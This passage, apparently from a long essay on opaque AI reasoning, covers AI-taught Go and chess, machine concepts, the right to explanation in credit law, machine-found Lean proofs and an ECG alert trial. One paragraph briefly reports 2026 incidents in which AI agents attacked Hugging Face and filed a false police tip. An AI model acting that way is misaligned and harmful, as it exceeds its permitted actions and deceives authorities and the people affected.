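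An earlier comparison suggests how they learned it. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals. For about a year and a half after Lee's defeat, players could study AlphaGo's games but could not query the program, and their play hardly improved. In October 2017, free programs such as Leela Zero began to show them the estimated chance of winning in any position and the likely reply to any alternative move. Players then improved markedly in the first 50 moves of a game, though not in the middle. Professionals who had no access to the programs during military service did not improve.

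Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that people learn from an AI's reasoning rather than from its actions alone. But the free programs also gave players unlimited practice, and the study cannot separate the two effects. The programs did not put their reasons into words, but players could ask what would happen after a different move as often as they liked. The hospital could give its doctors something similar, a tool that strengthens or weakens the texture in a scan and shows how the score changes.

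Not everyone benefited equally. *Computers and chess masters* describes research in which younger Go players improved considerably more than older ones.

The new ideas also changed some parts of the game less than AlphaGo's reputation suggests. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied 118,348 human games played since 1600, concentrating on the first two moves. The mix of openings changed unusually fast in 2018, but the pace of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level. Because this measure compares each year with the one before, the slowdown means that players settled on a new mix, not that they returned to the old one. Even so, a map of the first 50 moves showed no new families of openings, whereas the experiments of the 1930s had produced radically new ones. Professionals seem mostly to have learned to play familiar kinds of games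 better.

Go players also get faster feedback than doctors. They can try an idea many times in a day and have a superhuman program correct them. A doctor may wait months to learn whether a patient had cancer, and may never find out about patients who had no biopsy.

### New words for machine concepts

Grandmasters learned a machine's concepts without words for them, but most people would need some way to talk about them. In *Alignment and Interpretability*, Been Kim (2023), who worked on the chess study, represents what humans know and what machines know as two overlapping circles. Interpretability researchers have mostly looked in the overlap. Kim thinks they should look for what only machines know and teach it to people.

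Kim compares explaining a machine's concepts to people with explaining *jeong*, a Korean word for an affection that grows slowly and is never romantic. A foreigner can learn it, but only by learning a good deal about Korean life. People and machines share much less background than two human cultures do.

Looking only for familiar concepts can mislead researchers. Kim and colleagues tested popular methods that highlight the parts of an image a classifier supposedly relied on. When they replaced the classifier's trained numbers with random ones, which made its answers meaningless, the highlighted images looked almost the same. People had been seeing sensible explanations in pictures that did not depend on what the model had learned.

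Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words. They mention a unit in a language model that researchers called the "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. People who see that name may assume that the unit matches their own idea of sentiment. A label such as *sentiment*ₘ, where M stands for machine, would remind them that the unit probably differs from that idea in ways they have yet to discover.

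A language model stores each word as a list of numbers. Hewitt and colleagues coin a word by adding one more list and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They adjust the new numbers, using examples of preferred and rejected answers, until prompts containing the word produce the preferred kind. One of their words controls the length of an answer, and another controls its variety. A third, *good*ₘ, stands for the model's own notion of a good answer, and people can study that notion by asking the model for answers that fit it.

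The first two words teach the machine human concepts, so only the third bears on whether people can learn from the machine. Hewitt and colleagues accept that someone can use a word without understanding it. A later paper by the same group, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), had models explain their new words in plain language. The researchers checked each explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the word. Some explanations contained words that had the right effect on the model but seemed unrelated to the concept when a person read them.

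### Would machines arrive at our concepts anyway?

People would have less to learn if machines tended to develop human concepts by themselves. The alignment researcher John Wentworth set out a reason to expect this in 2021, which he called the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. A flask of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but almost none of the detail about them matters to someone across the room. Temperature, pressure and volume are enough:

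P(distant events | every detail) ≈ P(distant events | short summary)

Wentworth hypothesizes that most things in the world allow such a summary, that the summaries are roughly the concepts people use, and that many different kinds of mind would learn them. If this is right, the concepts come from the structure of the world, and a machine that models the world well will learn them too.

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* suggests that machines are more likely to develop concepts people lack in some areas than in others. There may be no better way to recognize a dog than by the features people already use. In physics, though, scientists have repeatedly replaced their concepts with more useful ones, and an advanced AI might continue the process. People also invent concepts for a particular purpose, such as the pawn, which nobody would need without chess. The hospital's texture could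 be like a new concept in physics, a sign of some biological process that medicine has yet to describe, or it could be like the pawn, a measurement useful only for sorting scans.

In a related paper, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue that as models improve, their internal representations become more alike, even when the models learn from different data. They argue that this happens because each new task rules out representations that cannot handle it. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

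Two models may store an input as lists of different lengths, so nobody can compare the numbers directly. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each model treats as similar. For each input i, they found the k inputs closest to it in model A and the k closest in model B, and counted how many appeared in both sets:

similarity = average over i of |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

Suppose a vision model processes photographs and a language model processes their captions. If a lizard picture and its caption share three of their ten nearest neighbours, the lizard scores 0.3. Two identical arrangements would score 1.

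Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Better language models were also more similar to vision models, although the highest score was only about 0.16. That is well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance when ten neighbours are picked from a thousand inputs, but it means the two kinds of model shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or real disagreement. They also note that systems built for a single purpose, like the hospital's program, might not converge.

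Later tests have supported a weaker version of the hypothesis. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated one text model's internal representations into another's without any matched examples, which would be impossible if the two had little structure in common. But these models had all learned from human writing, so they may have inherited that structure from people. In 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that larger networks score higher on common similarity measures simply because they are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still tended to agree about which inputs are close neighbours.

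These tests compare machines with one another, and machines could converge on concepts that people lack. Chen and Bonner found that the features most widely shared among machines also match human brain activity best, which is more direct evidence of convergence with people. But the vision models that Muttenthaler and colleagues studied matched human judgements about broad categories poorly until they received extra training on human judgements.

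### Past human level

The interpretability researcher Chris Olah has suggested that machine concepts may converge with human ones only temporarily. Evan Hubinger described the idea in 2019 with a curve showing how easy models are to understand as they become more capable. In his account, very simple models are easy to understand, and somewhat better ones are harder because they rely on confused concepts. Models become easier to understand again as they approach human ability and form clear concepts like ours, but beyond that point their concepts become increasingly alien.

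Hewitt and colleagues also expect the gap to widen, since a superhuman machine can by definition do things people don't know how to do. But a machine can outperform people without using concepts they lack. A pocket calculator outperforms everyone at multiplication using ideas that children learn. Schut and colleagues distinguish advantages that come from computing power, like the calculator's, from those that come from new knowledge or new ways of reasoning with old knowledge.

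In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report evidence that looks like the far side of Olah's curve. They tried to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, in the internal numbers of a chess model that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. In early layers, they could tell whether a concept was present with up to 85 percent accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had usually dropped to between 50 and 65 percent, where guessing gives about 50. They conclude that models become more alien as they optimize for performance.

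But the experiment compared the layers of one fully trained model, not weaker models with stronger ones. A network's last layers turn the results of earlier layers into a choice of move, and they may discard information about the centre that is no longer needed. The model is also no stronger than the best human players, so Olah's curve would put it near the peak of readability.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the model on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that memorized openings are useless. With their best method, accuracy on the six concepts fell by 4 to 11 percentage points. This suggests that the model's versions of the concepts depend partly on familiar arrangements of pieces.

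By contrast, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found that AlphaZero, which is clearly superhuman, developed many human chess concepts during training, though nobody had programmed them in. Together with the other chess study, this suggests that AlphaZero learned much of what people know, as well as some concepts that people didn't have. A better test of Olah's conjecture would look for the same concepts in a series of models ranging from below human level to well above it.

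### What shared concepts would leave unsettled

If machines did converge on human concepts, overseers would have an easier job. They could look inside a model for the concept of deception, for example, with some confidence that it was there. They would still have to check whether the concept affected the decision in question.

Sharing concepts does not mean sharing aims. A con artist needs to understand trust as well as an honest friend does, and two chess players can agree about everything on the board while each tries to win.

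A concept can also be easy to teach but mistaken. If the texture came from one of the hospital's scanners, doctors could learn to see it just as well, and would then make the same errors as the program. People who study KataGo's play would likewise learn nothing from it about the rings it fails to detect. People who learn a concept from a machine need evidence for it from outside that machine, such as results from another hospital or a biological explanation.

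Most people may be unable to learn even a sound concept. Schut and colleagues chose players from the top 0.004 percent in the world because they thought only such experts would be close enough to AlphaZero's ideas to learn them. Kim spent hours, if not days, trying to understand a single example. A few specialists at the hospital might learn to read the texture well enough to oversee the program, but the patient deciding about a biopsy sees nothing in the scan. She already relies on radiologists to see what she cannot, but she can ask another radiologist to look at the same nodule. A second opinion on the texture could come only from someone who had learned to see it, and that person may well have learned from the same program.

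## Are people owed reasons even when the system is right?

People who cannot learn a machine's concept may still have to live with decisions that depend on it. Suppose Ana asks her bank for a car loan. The bank's model analyzes 18 months of her account records and finds a pattern in the timing and size of her payments. Among past borrowers with this pattern, 30% failed to repay, compared with 5% of the others, and the difference has held in every year and region the bank has checked. The pattern is not late payment, a low balance or gambling. The bank's analysts can detect it, but they have no name for it and don't know why it is associated with default. The bank turns Ana down because of the pattern, although she has never missed a payment.

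The model is right in that it estimates the risk accurately. But 70 of every 100 people with the pattern would repay, and Ana may be one of them. Ordinary credit rules also reject people who would repay, including many applicants with heavy debts, but those applicants at least know what counted against them.

### Planning and contesting

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a strong interest in *informed self-advocacy*, the ability to represent their interests to decision-makers and to pursue them within an institution's rules. People need to know the rules beforehand to plan how to meet them, and afterwards to challenge mistakes. They also need this knowledge to have any say in what the rules should be. Vredenburgh's example of someone without this ability is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, whom the authorities arrest and execute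 without ever telling him the charge.

On this view, the interest is strong enough to support a right only in hierarchical institutions that people cannot reasonably avoid. Some of these institutions use coercion. Others control goods that are very hard to do without, as lenders do in a society where people need credit to carry out their plans.

Ana cannot plan, because she doesn't know whether to save more, pay her bills earlier or close an account. Even a list of payments to move might not help. If the pattern is only a symptom of something else, she could change her payment dates and get the loan without becoming more likely to repay it. If enough customers did the same, the pattern would stop predicting default. Vredenburgh therefore wants decision-makers to explain both the rule they apply and what generally causes the outcome they care about, which here is repayment. The bank can tell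 Ana what usually helps people repay their loans, but it can't explain how any of that relates to the pattern.

She can contest some errors without understanding the model. If the bank mixed another customer's payments with hers, she could find the mistake by checking her own records. Objecting to the use of the pattern is harder. Vredenburgh describes the case of Kyle Behm, a job applicant in the United States whom several employers rejected after personality tests. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint. Few people could bring a complaint with so little information. An applicant who learns only that an employer rejected her because of her credit score may not realize that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that this inference is doubtful. She needs to know why the employer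 considers the rule appropriate, which Vredenburgh calls a *normative explanation*.

A right also can't place too great a burden on those who must respect it. Vredenburgh allows an institution to decide with a complex model and explain its decisions with simpler rules that approximate it. A general description of the method can be enough. The Australian government once used a program that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. When campaigners publicized this, people with irregular work could see why their debt notices were wrong, even without explanations of their individual cases. Vredenburgh would also give people free expert help, much as welfare offices assign caseworkers.

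However, simple rules may not describe Ana's case accurately. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (Demichelis, 2024) discusses LIME, a tool that estimates which inputs mattered most to a single decision. LIME's developers concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model. If the bank's simplified rules list Ana's savings as the reason when the payment pattern caused the refusal, she may spend a year saving and be refused again.

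Vredenburgh argues that the right to explanation rules out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to meet the rules, at least when the stakes are high and the procedure imposes harms or grants entitlements. When a procedure grants benefits, a more abstract explanation may be enough. Vredenburgh treats credit as an entitlement, so the bank probably could not use its model, however accurate. But Vredenburgh adds that detailed explanations of any one scoring model matter less where the government requires banks to use several, so that conclusion depends on the surrounding market.

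*No right to an explanation*, a forthcoming philosophy paper, argues the opposite, that people have no such right in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. Some of Ana's interests do not depend on an explanation. Access to another lender with a different model might be worth more to her than a full explanation of this lender's model. Vredenburgh accepts part of this, noting that an explanation achieves little without an appeals process and that institutions should sometimes create more ways to get a scarce good instead of advising people on the only one.

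### Power and its reasons

Other arguments start from the power of the decision-maker. MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation* summarizes the philosopher Seth Lazar's argument that the public must be able to know how those who govern use their power, and to challenge it if necessary. Opaque systems could make this impossible. The argument applies most clearly to the state. If a tax office used payment patterns like Ana's to choose whom to investigate, voters could not judge whether it was using its powers properly, even if the investigations usually found unpaid tax.

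Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, reaches a similar conclusion by defining *legitimacy* sociologically, as the widespread belief among people subject to a power that its holders exercise it rightfully. People who cannot tell why a system acted will experience even its correct decisions as arbitrary, so Abiri considers opacity a defect in legitimacy however accurate the system is. The main example is social media, where platforms gave people far more access to speech and audiences, yet the public came to question why a few companies should set the rules. Abiri extends the argument to other private firms with public-facing power, which might include a large bank.

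But Abiri does not ask for an explanation of every output. Where that is infeasible, an institution can publish stable principles stating what the system is for and what it will not do, send short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and offer a review with a real chance of changing the outcome. The bank could do much of this and still use the pattern.

A definition that depends on belief is awkward because people can be content with false reasons. If the bank sent Ana a courteous letter falsely citing her savings, she might accept the refusal as fair. Lazar's argument gives a clearer ground for objecting to the letter, because it is about whether people can actually know and challenge how others govern them.

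The law also judges conduct partly by its reasons. The bank may refuse Ana a loan because of her debts but not because she is a woman, even though the result for her is the same. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter argue that AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and they describe the incidents of 2026 in the language of criminal law. They call the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face a conspiracy, which in law usually requires an agreement to do something unlawful. They also mention agents built by Anthropic that submitted a false tip to a real police department. A person who makes a false report typically commits an offence only if she knows it is false. Courts do not try AI agents, but an investigator would still want to know what the agent had treated as true, because that affects what its developer should have foreseen and now has to fix.

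But the law can impose liability regardless of reasons. A dairy that sells contaminated milk may have to pay compensation whatever it knew or intended, and lawmakers could likewise hold a bank responsible for what its model does. Outcomes can also provide evidence about a model's reasons. The analysts can check whether the payment pattern is more common among women, and whether it still predicts default among women alone and among men alone. If it predicts default within each group, it is more than a stand-in for sex.

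### Treatments nobody could explain

In a well-known 2019 paper on opaque systems in medicine, the philosopher Alex John London responded to demands for explanation by arguing that knowledge of causes in medicine is often incomplete, and that careful evidence of a system's accuracy and reliability can matter more than an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone understood how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilizes mood, even after decades of use. Plausible explanations can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which made sense physiologically, until a trial found that several of these drugs increased deaths.

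A patient who takes lithium still receives a recognizable reason to believe that it works, even without an explanation of how, because people with her condition did better on it in trials. She knows her diagnosis and can ask another doctor whether it is correct. The bank could try to give Ana the same type of reason by telling her that customers with records like hers default six times as often. But only the model can detect that resemblance, so Ana cannot check it as the patient can check her diagnosis.

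Another difference between the two women is that the lithium patient can decline a treatment her doctor offers for her own good, while Ana has no say when the bank refuses her to protect its money. London's argument therefore supports the hospital's scan program better than it supports the bank's model. If the program finds a tumour that the doctors missed, the patient gains from its accuracy and can still decline the biopsy. In Ana's case, the gains from accuracy go to the bank and perhaps to other borrowers, who may pay lower interest.

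### The charge of a double standard

A human loan officer might have refused Ana for reasons that were just as obscure, even to the officer. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often do not know what influenced them. Shoppers in one experiment compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and when asked whether it might have mattered, nearly all said no.

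In 2019, John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people who demand transparency from algorithms often hold them to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Judges explain their sentences by citing facts, beliefs and aims, and nobody asks what happened in their brains. Zerilli and colleagues think the same kind of explanation should be enough for machines.

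This is a serious objection to any demand for a complete account of a model's workings. It is a weaker defense of the bank, which cannot give even the kind of explanation a judge gives. Suppose a loan officer tells Ana that her savings are too low, when the officer in fact disliked her accent. The stated reason is not the real one, as can also happen with a language model's written reasoning, but Ana can still use it. If she shows that the bank lent to people with smaller savings, the refusal loses its justification, whatever the officer's motive. Stating a reason also commits the officer to applying the same standard to the next applicant. The payment pattern gives Ana no way to compare her case with other applicants'.

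A model's odd preference can also affect far more people than an officer's odd prejudice. Customers and colleagues might never notice the officer's prejudice, but the officer may decide only a few hundred applications a year, while a model may decide millions.

This gets worse when lenders all use the same model. Suppose each of three lenders wrongly turns away one good applicant in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will refuse only one good applicant in 1,000. If they share a model, all three will refuse one in ten. The real difference is smaller, because prejudices spread through a society and human lenders' mistakes are never entirely unrelated. Still, an applicant who meets an unreasonable loan officer can try another lender, and a shared model removes much of that protection.

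People also know a good deal about how other people go wrong. A manager who reviews the officer's decisions can look for tiredness, favouritism or dislike of foreigners, because the manager has the same weaknesses. Nobody has similar knowledge of a model that responds to the rhythm of payments. Even if the model's record is excellent, the bank cannot tell from it what kind of case will lead to a foolish decision, as with KataGo's blind spot for rings of stones.

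These differences justify testing a widely used model more strictly than a single employee. They do not alone show that the bank owes Ana an explanation, since thorough testing could catch many of the faults an explanation would reveal. The bank may also be able to afford a higher standard for the model, because it can spread the cost of studying it over millions of decisions.

The comparison may eventually favour machines. The bank can run its model on Ana's application thousands of times, changing only her name or one other detail each time, while a loan officer cannot forget the application and judge it afresh.

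*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) applies a broader version of this thought to government. It describes a "capability-accountability trap", in which officials need expertise to handle complex problems, but that expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, legislators and the public to follow. Procedures meant to solve the problem have added to it. A recent revision of the American air-quality standard for fine particles took three years to change one number, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble. Caputo thinks AI could translate technical material for outsiders and bring out the assumptions behind an agency's conclusion. More speculatively, advances in alignment and in methods for looking inside models might let overseers verify an agency's reasoning in ways that are impossible with human officials.

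For this, Caputo says, people need to understand the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it. The proposals include a dossier on the purpose, testing and versions of each AI system an agency uses, and new legal procedures when a model update effectively changes the rules. Courts would give more weight to decisions by agencies that had properly audited their systems.

Whether AI becomes easier to inspect than officials depends on choices that developers haven't made yet, and OpenAI and AISI both report that the newest language models are becoming harder to monitor. Rerunning a model also answers only some of people's questions. The bank can discover that Ana would have got the loan if she had paid her rent four days earlier. That result is more reliable than an officer's memory, but it doesn't explain why the date she paid her rent should count.

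### What European law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, a 2023 ruling found that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender therefore cannot avoid the rule just by buying the score from another company.

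In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of what the right includes. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. But the score the scoring firm showed her suggested that her credit was very good, and the firm told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the firm should disclose its formula, the values it had assigned to her, and a list of scores it had calculated in the same way over twelve months.

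The Court of Justice held that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how a decision-making system works and of its result. The firm using the system must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" concisely and intelligibly, so that the person can understand which of their data the firm used and can contest the decision. A complicated formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The system's complexity does not excuse the firm. If the firm says that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

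The ruling requires a faithful explanation, since "actually applied" would exclude an invented reason about Ana's savings, but it doesn't require the system to rely on recognizable reasons. The Court said that a national court could accept an explanation of the extent to which a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. An accurate model that nobody fully understands could meet that test if the changes are simple enough to state. If Ana would have got the loan had she paid her rent four days earlier, the bank can tell her so. But if the smallest change that would have altered the result involves adjusting 40 payments, each by a different amount, a list of those adjustments would probably be no more concise or intelligible than the formula.

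Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right for people seriously affected by certain AI-assisted decisions. They can ask the organization that made the decision for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including assessments of people's creditworthiness. It also covers decisions that an employee makes based on a system's output, which the GDPR right may not cover. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

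Under the Act as enacted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules that classify systems as high-risk, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. The proposal did not change the date of Article 86, but the right covers only high-risk systems, so it would apply to few systems until the classification rules took effect.

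Article 86 requires less of the system than the data protection ruling appears to. The bank must say what part the model played and what the decision mainly depended on. It could plausibly comply by telling Ana that the model's score was decisive, that the score came from her account records, and that no employee overrode it. The article does not require the bank to name the pattern or show that it is a sensible ground for refusing a loan.

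### What American law requires

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Official commentary, quoted in the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the commentary's example, a lender must disclose "age of automobile" if it was a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

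So the rule requires faithful reasons but expressly allows unrecognizable ones. It can still exclude some models, because the lender has to name the factors. If the bank's model used a measured quantity such as the average gap between payments, the bank could cite that without explaining why it's relevant. If the model relied on a pattern scattered across thousands of raw transactions, "your account activity" would hardly be specific. In the 2022 document, the CFPB concluded that lenders may not use complex algorithms that prevent them from giving specific and accurate reasons. It also warned that tools which explain a model after the fact only approximate it, and that a lender must be able to check the accuracy of those explanations.

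On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew that document and a later one on the same duty, along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the agency called the withdrawal "not necessarily final" and said it would reduce its enforcement to what statutes require. The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so the bank still owes Ana specific and accurate reasons. Consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court, according to the advocacy group NCLC (2025). But the agency is less likely to act against a lender that gives vague reasons.

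The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, none of which concerns the statement of reasons. One matters a good deal for models like the bank's because it removes the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a practice that fell more heavily on one group, even without intending to discriminate. A separate rule, which KPMG summarizes, drops the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, so regulators will have less information for comparing how lenders explain their refusals.

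The effects test was well suited to patterns nobody can name, because it starts from outcomes. If the payment pattern excluded far more women than men, a court could ask the bank to justify using it even if nobody had worked out what the pattern meant. Without the test, a woman who brings a claim under Regulation B has to show that the bank treated her differently because of her sex. That requires evidence of the bank's reasons, and the bank may be unable to say what the pattern means.

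## When should reasoning that nobody can follow be accepted?

Ana may be owed reasons even if her bank's model is accurate. But someone first has to show that it is accurate, and the bank's analysts cannot do this by following its reasoning. Mathematicians, doctors and weather forecasters have all had to decide whether to accept results they could not follow, and each group found something else to rely on.

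### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and it was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. There was no paper for people to read, and *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that versions in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading the Lean code at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days.

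The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They could do this quickly because checking a formal proof takes no insight. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Every step must be an axiom or follow from earlier steps by a fixed rule. One such rule is that if A is true, and A implies B, then B is true. A program can check every step and reject the proof if any step breaks the rules, even if nobody knows why the author took those steps.

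A checker cannot tell whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates this with a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a meaningful sentence but would reject any attempt to prove it. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If someone defined "prime" so that no number qualified, any claim about all primes would be true because there would be no primes to contradict it, and a proof of it would pass every check.

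People therefore still have to read the statement and the definitions it depends on. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Other theorems require much more reading. The company Axiom used about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions to state the classification of finite simple groups, a famous result in algebra. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the hardest of these definitions. About 290 OpenAI results were published with Lean code in October, but for roughly 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

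Software did the rest of the checking. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Lean has had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof through, but a single bug is unlikely to affect every checker. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, so it contained no hidden assumption.

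On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It proves the same theorems and passed six checkers, but it did not immediately make the proof understandable. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, a 265-page working draft from 22 November, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen assumptions and proves none of them outright. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three new results by how well people had digested them and put this one last.

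A check in Lean also doesn't show that a written argument accompanying the code is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model produced a valid proof using the correct factors, so Lean accepted the theorem even though the written argument was wrong.

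Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At one step the paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean code needs five and reaches a weaker bound by a different argument. They say the Lean check is no evidence that the paper is right, though they do not say it is wrong. As with other unfaithful explanations, the verified result makes the paper's argument seem more credible, even though that argument was not what Lean checked.

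A readable proof is not necessarily safer. On the day Alpöge released the Lean proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, within about eight hours several people had reported problems they had found with help from AI models.

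### Easy to check, hard to find

Some results are so easy to check that nobody has to trust a proof checker. The Jacobian conjecture was about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if a map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it.

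In July 2026 Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, wrote out a map, found using the AI model Fable, that disproves this. With u = 1 + xy, the map sends (x, y, z) to three numbers:

- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A student can check with pencil and paper that the determinant is −2 everywhere and that the map still sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Because two points go to the same place, the map has no inverse.

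The map was hard to find because its determinant could have had 1,329 coefficients besides the constant, all of which had to cancel, and each of the three formulas has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thought brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. Others later explained the map geometrically, but mathematicians did not need the explanation to know that the conjecture was false.

In the 1970s, philosophers were already debating proofs that nobody could read. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used more than a thousand hours of computer time to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that a proof had always been something a mathematician could survey from beginning to end. He imagined Martian mathematicians who have a genius called Simon. At first they check Simon's proofs, but later the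 proofs become too long, and they accept new theorems because "Simon says". Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer was similar. He argued that by accepting the theorem, mathematicians had let something like an experiment into their proofs, though he did not conclude that the theorem was doubtful.

Mathematicians have since formalized the four-colour theorem too, as Hales notes. Formalization answers part of the objection, because anyone can run several independent checkers on the same proof, whereas the Martians could not examine Simon. An experimental element remains, since people still rely on computers working as expected. But they also rely on human readers, who sometimes miss errors in long proofs.

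Tymoczko's worry has returned as a practical question about what researchers should be able to do. For its 2027 meeting, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires authors to submit a 20-to-30-minute video explaining each paper. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the requirement exists because AI has made it much easier for authors to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them. An author must appear in the video and give the talk personally. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

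The conference could therefore turn away a correct theorem. Its organizers want a meeting where people can answer questions about their work and discuss what to do next, which a proof checker cannot provide. The rule is a reason to value understanding, but not to doubt a result that nobody understands. Alpöge acknowledged releasing the Riemann proof before mastering much of the mathematics around it, but this did not make the proof less correct.

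### An alarm without a reason

Doctors can test whether a warning helps, even though they can't prove that a patient is in danger. In *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a model that reads an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and estimates the patient's risk of dying. Their trial included 39 doctors and 15,965 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan.

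The trial randomly assigned patients to two groups. In one group, a patient's doctor received a message when the model rated the patient as high-risk. Patients in the other group received ordinary care. The message ended, "Please intensively attend to the patient's conditions," according to The Educated Patient's *ECG Alerts Powered by AI Could Reduce Deadly Cardiac Events*. The doctor could open the ECG recording and the prediction, but the message gave no medical reason for the rating.

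Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the first group had died, compared with 4.3 percent in the second, or about 7 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in age, illness and everything else, including things nobody measured, so the difference must come from the warnings or from chance. Chance is hard to rule out because the data are compatible with a reduction in the death rate of anywhere from 1 to 30 percent.

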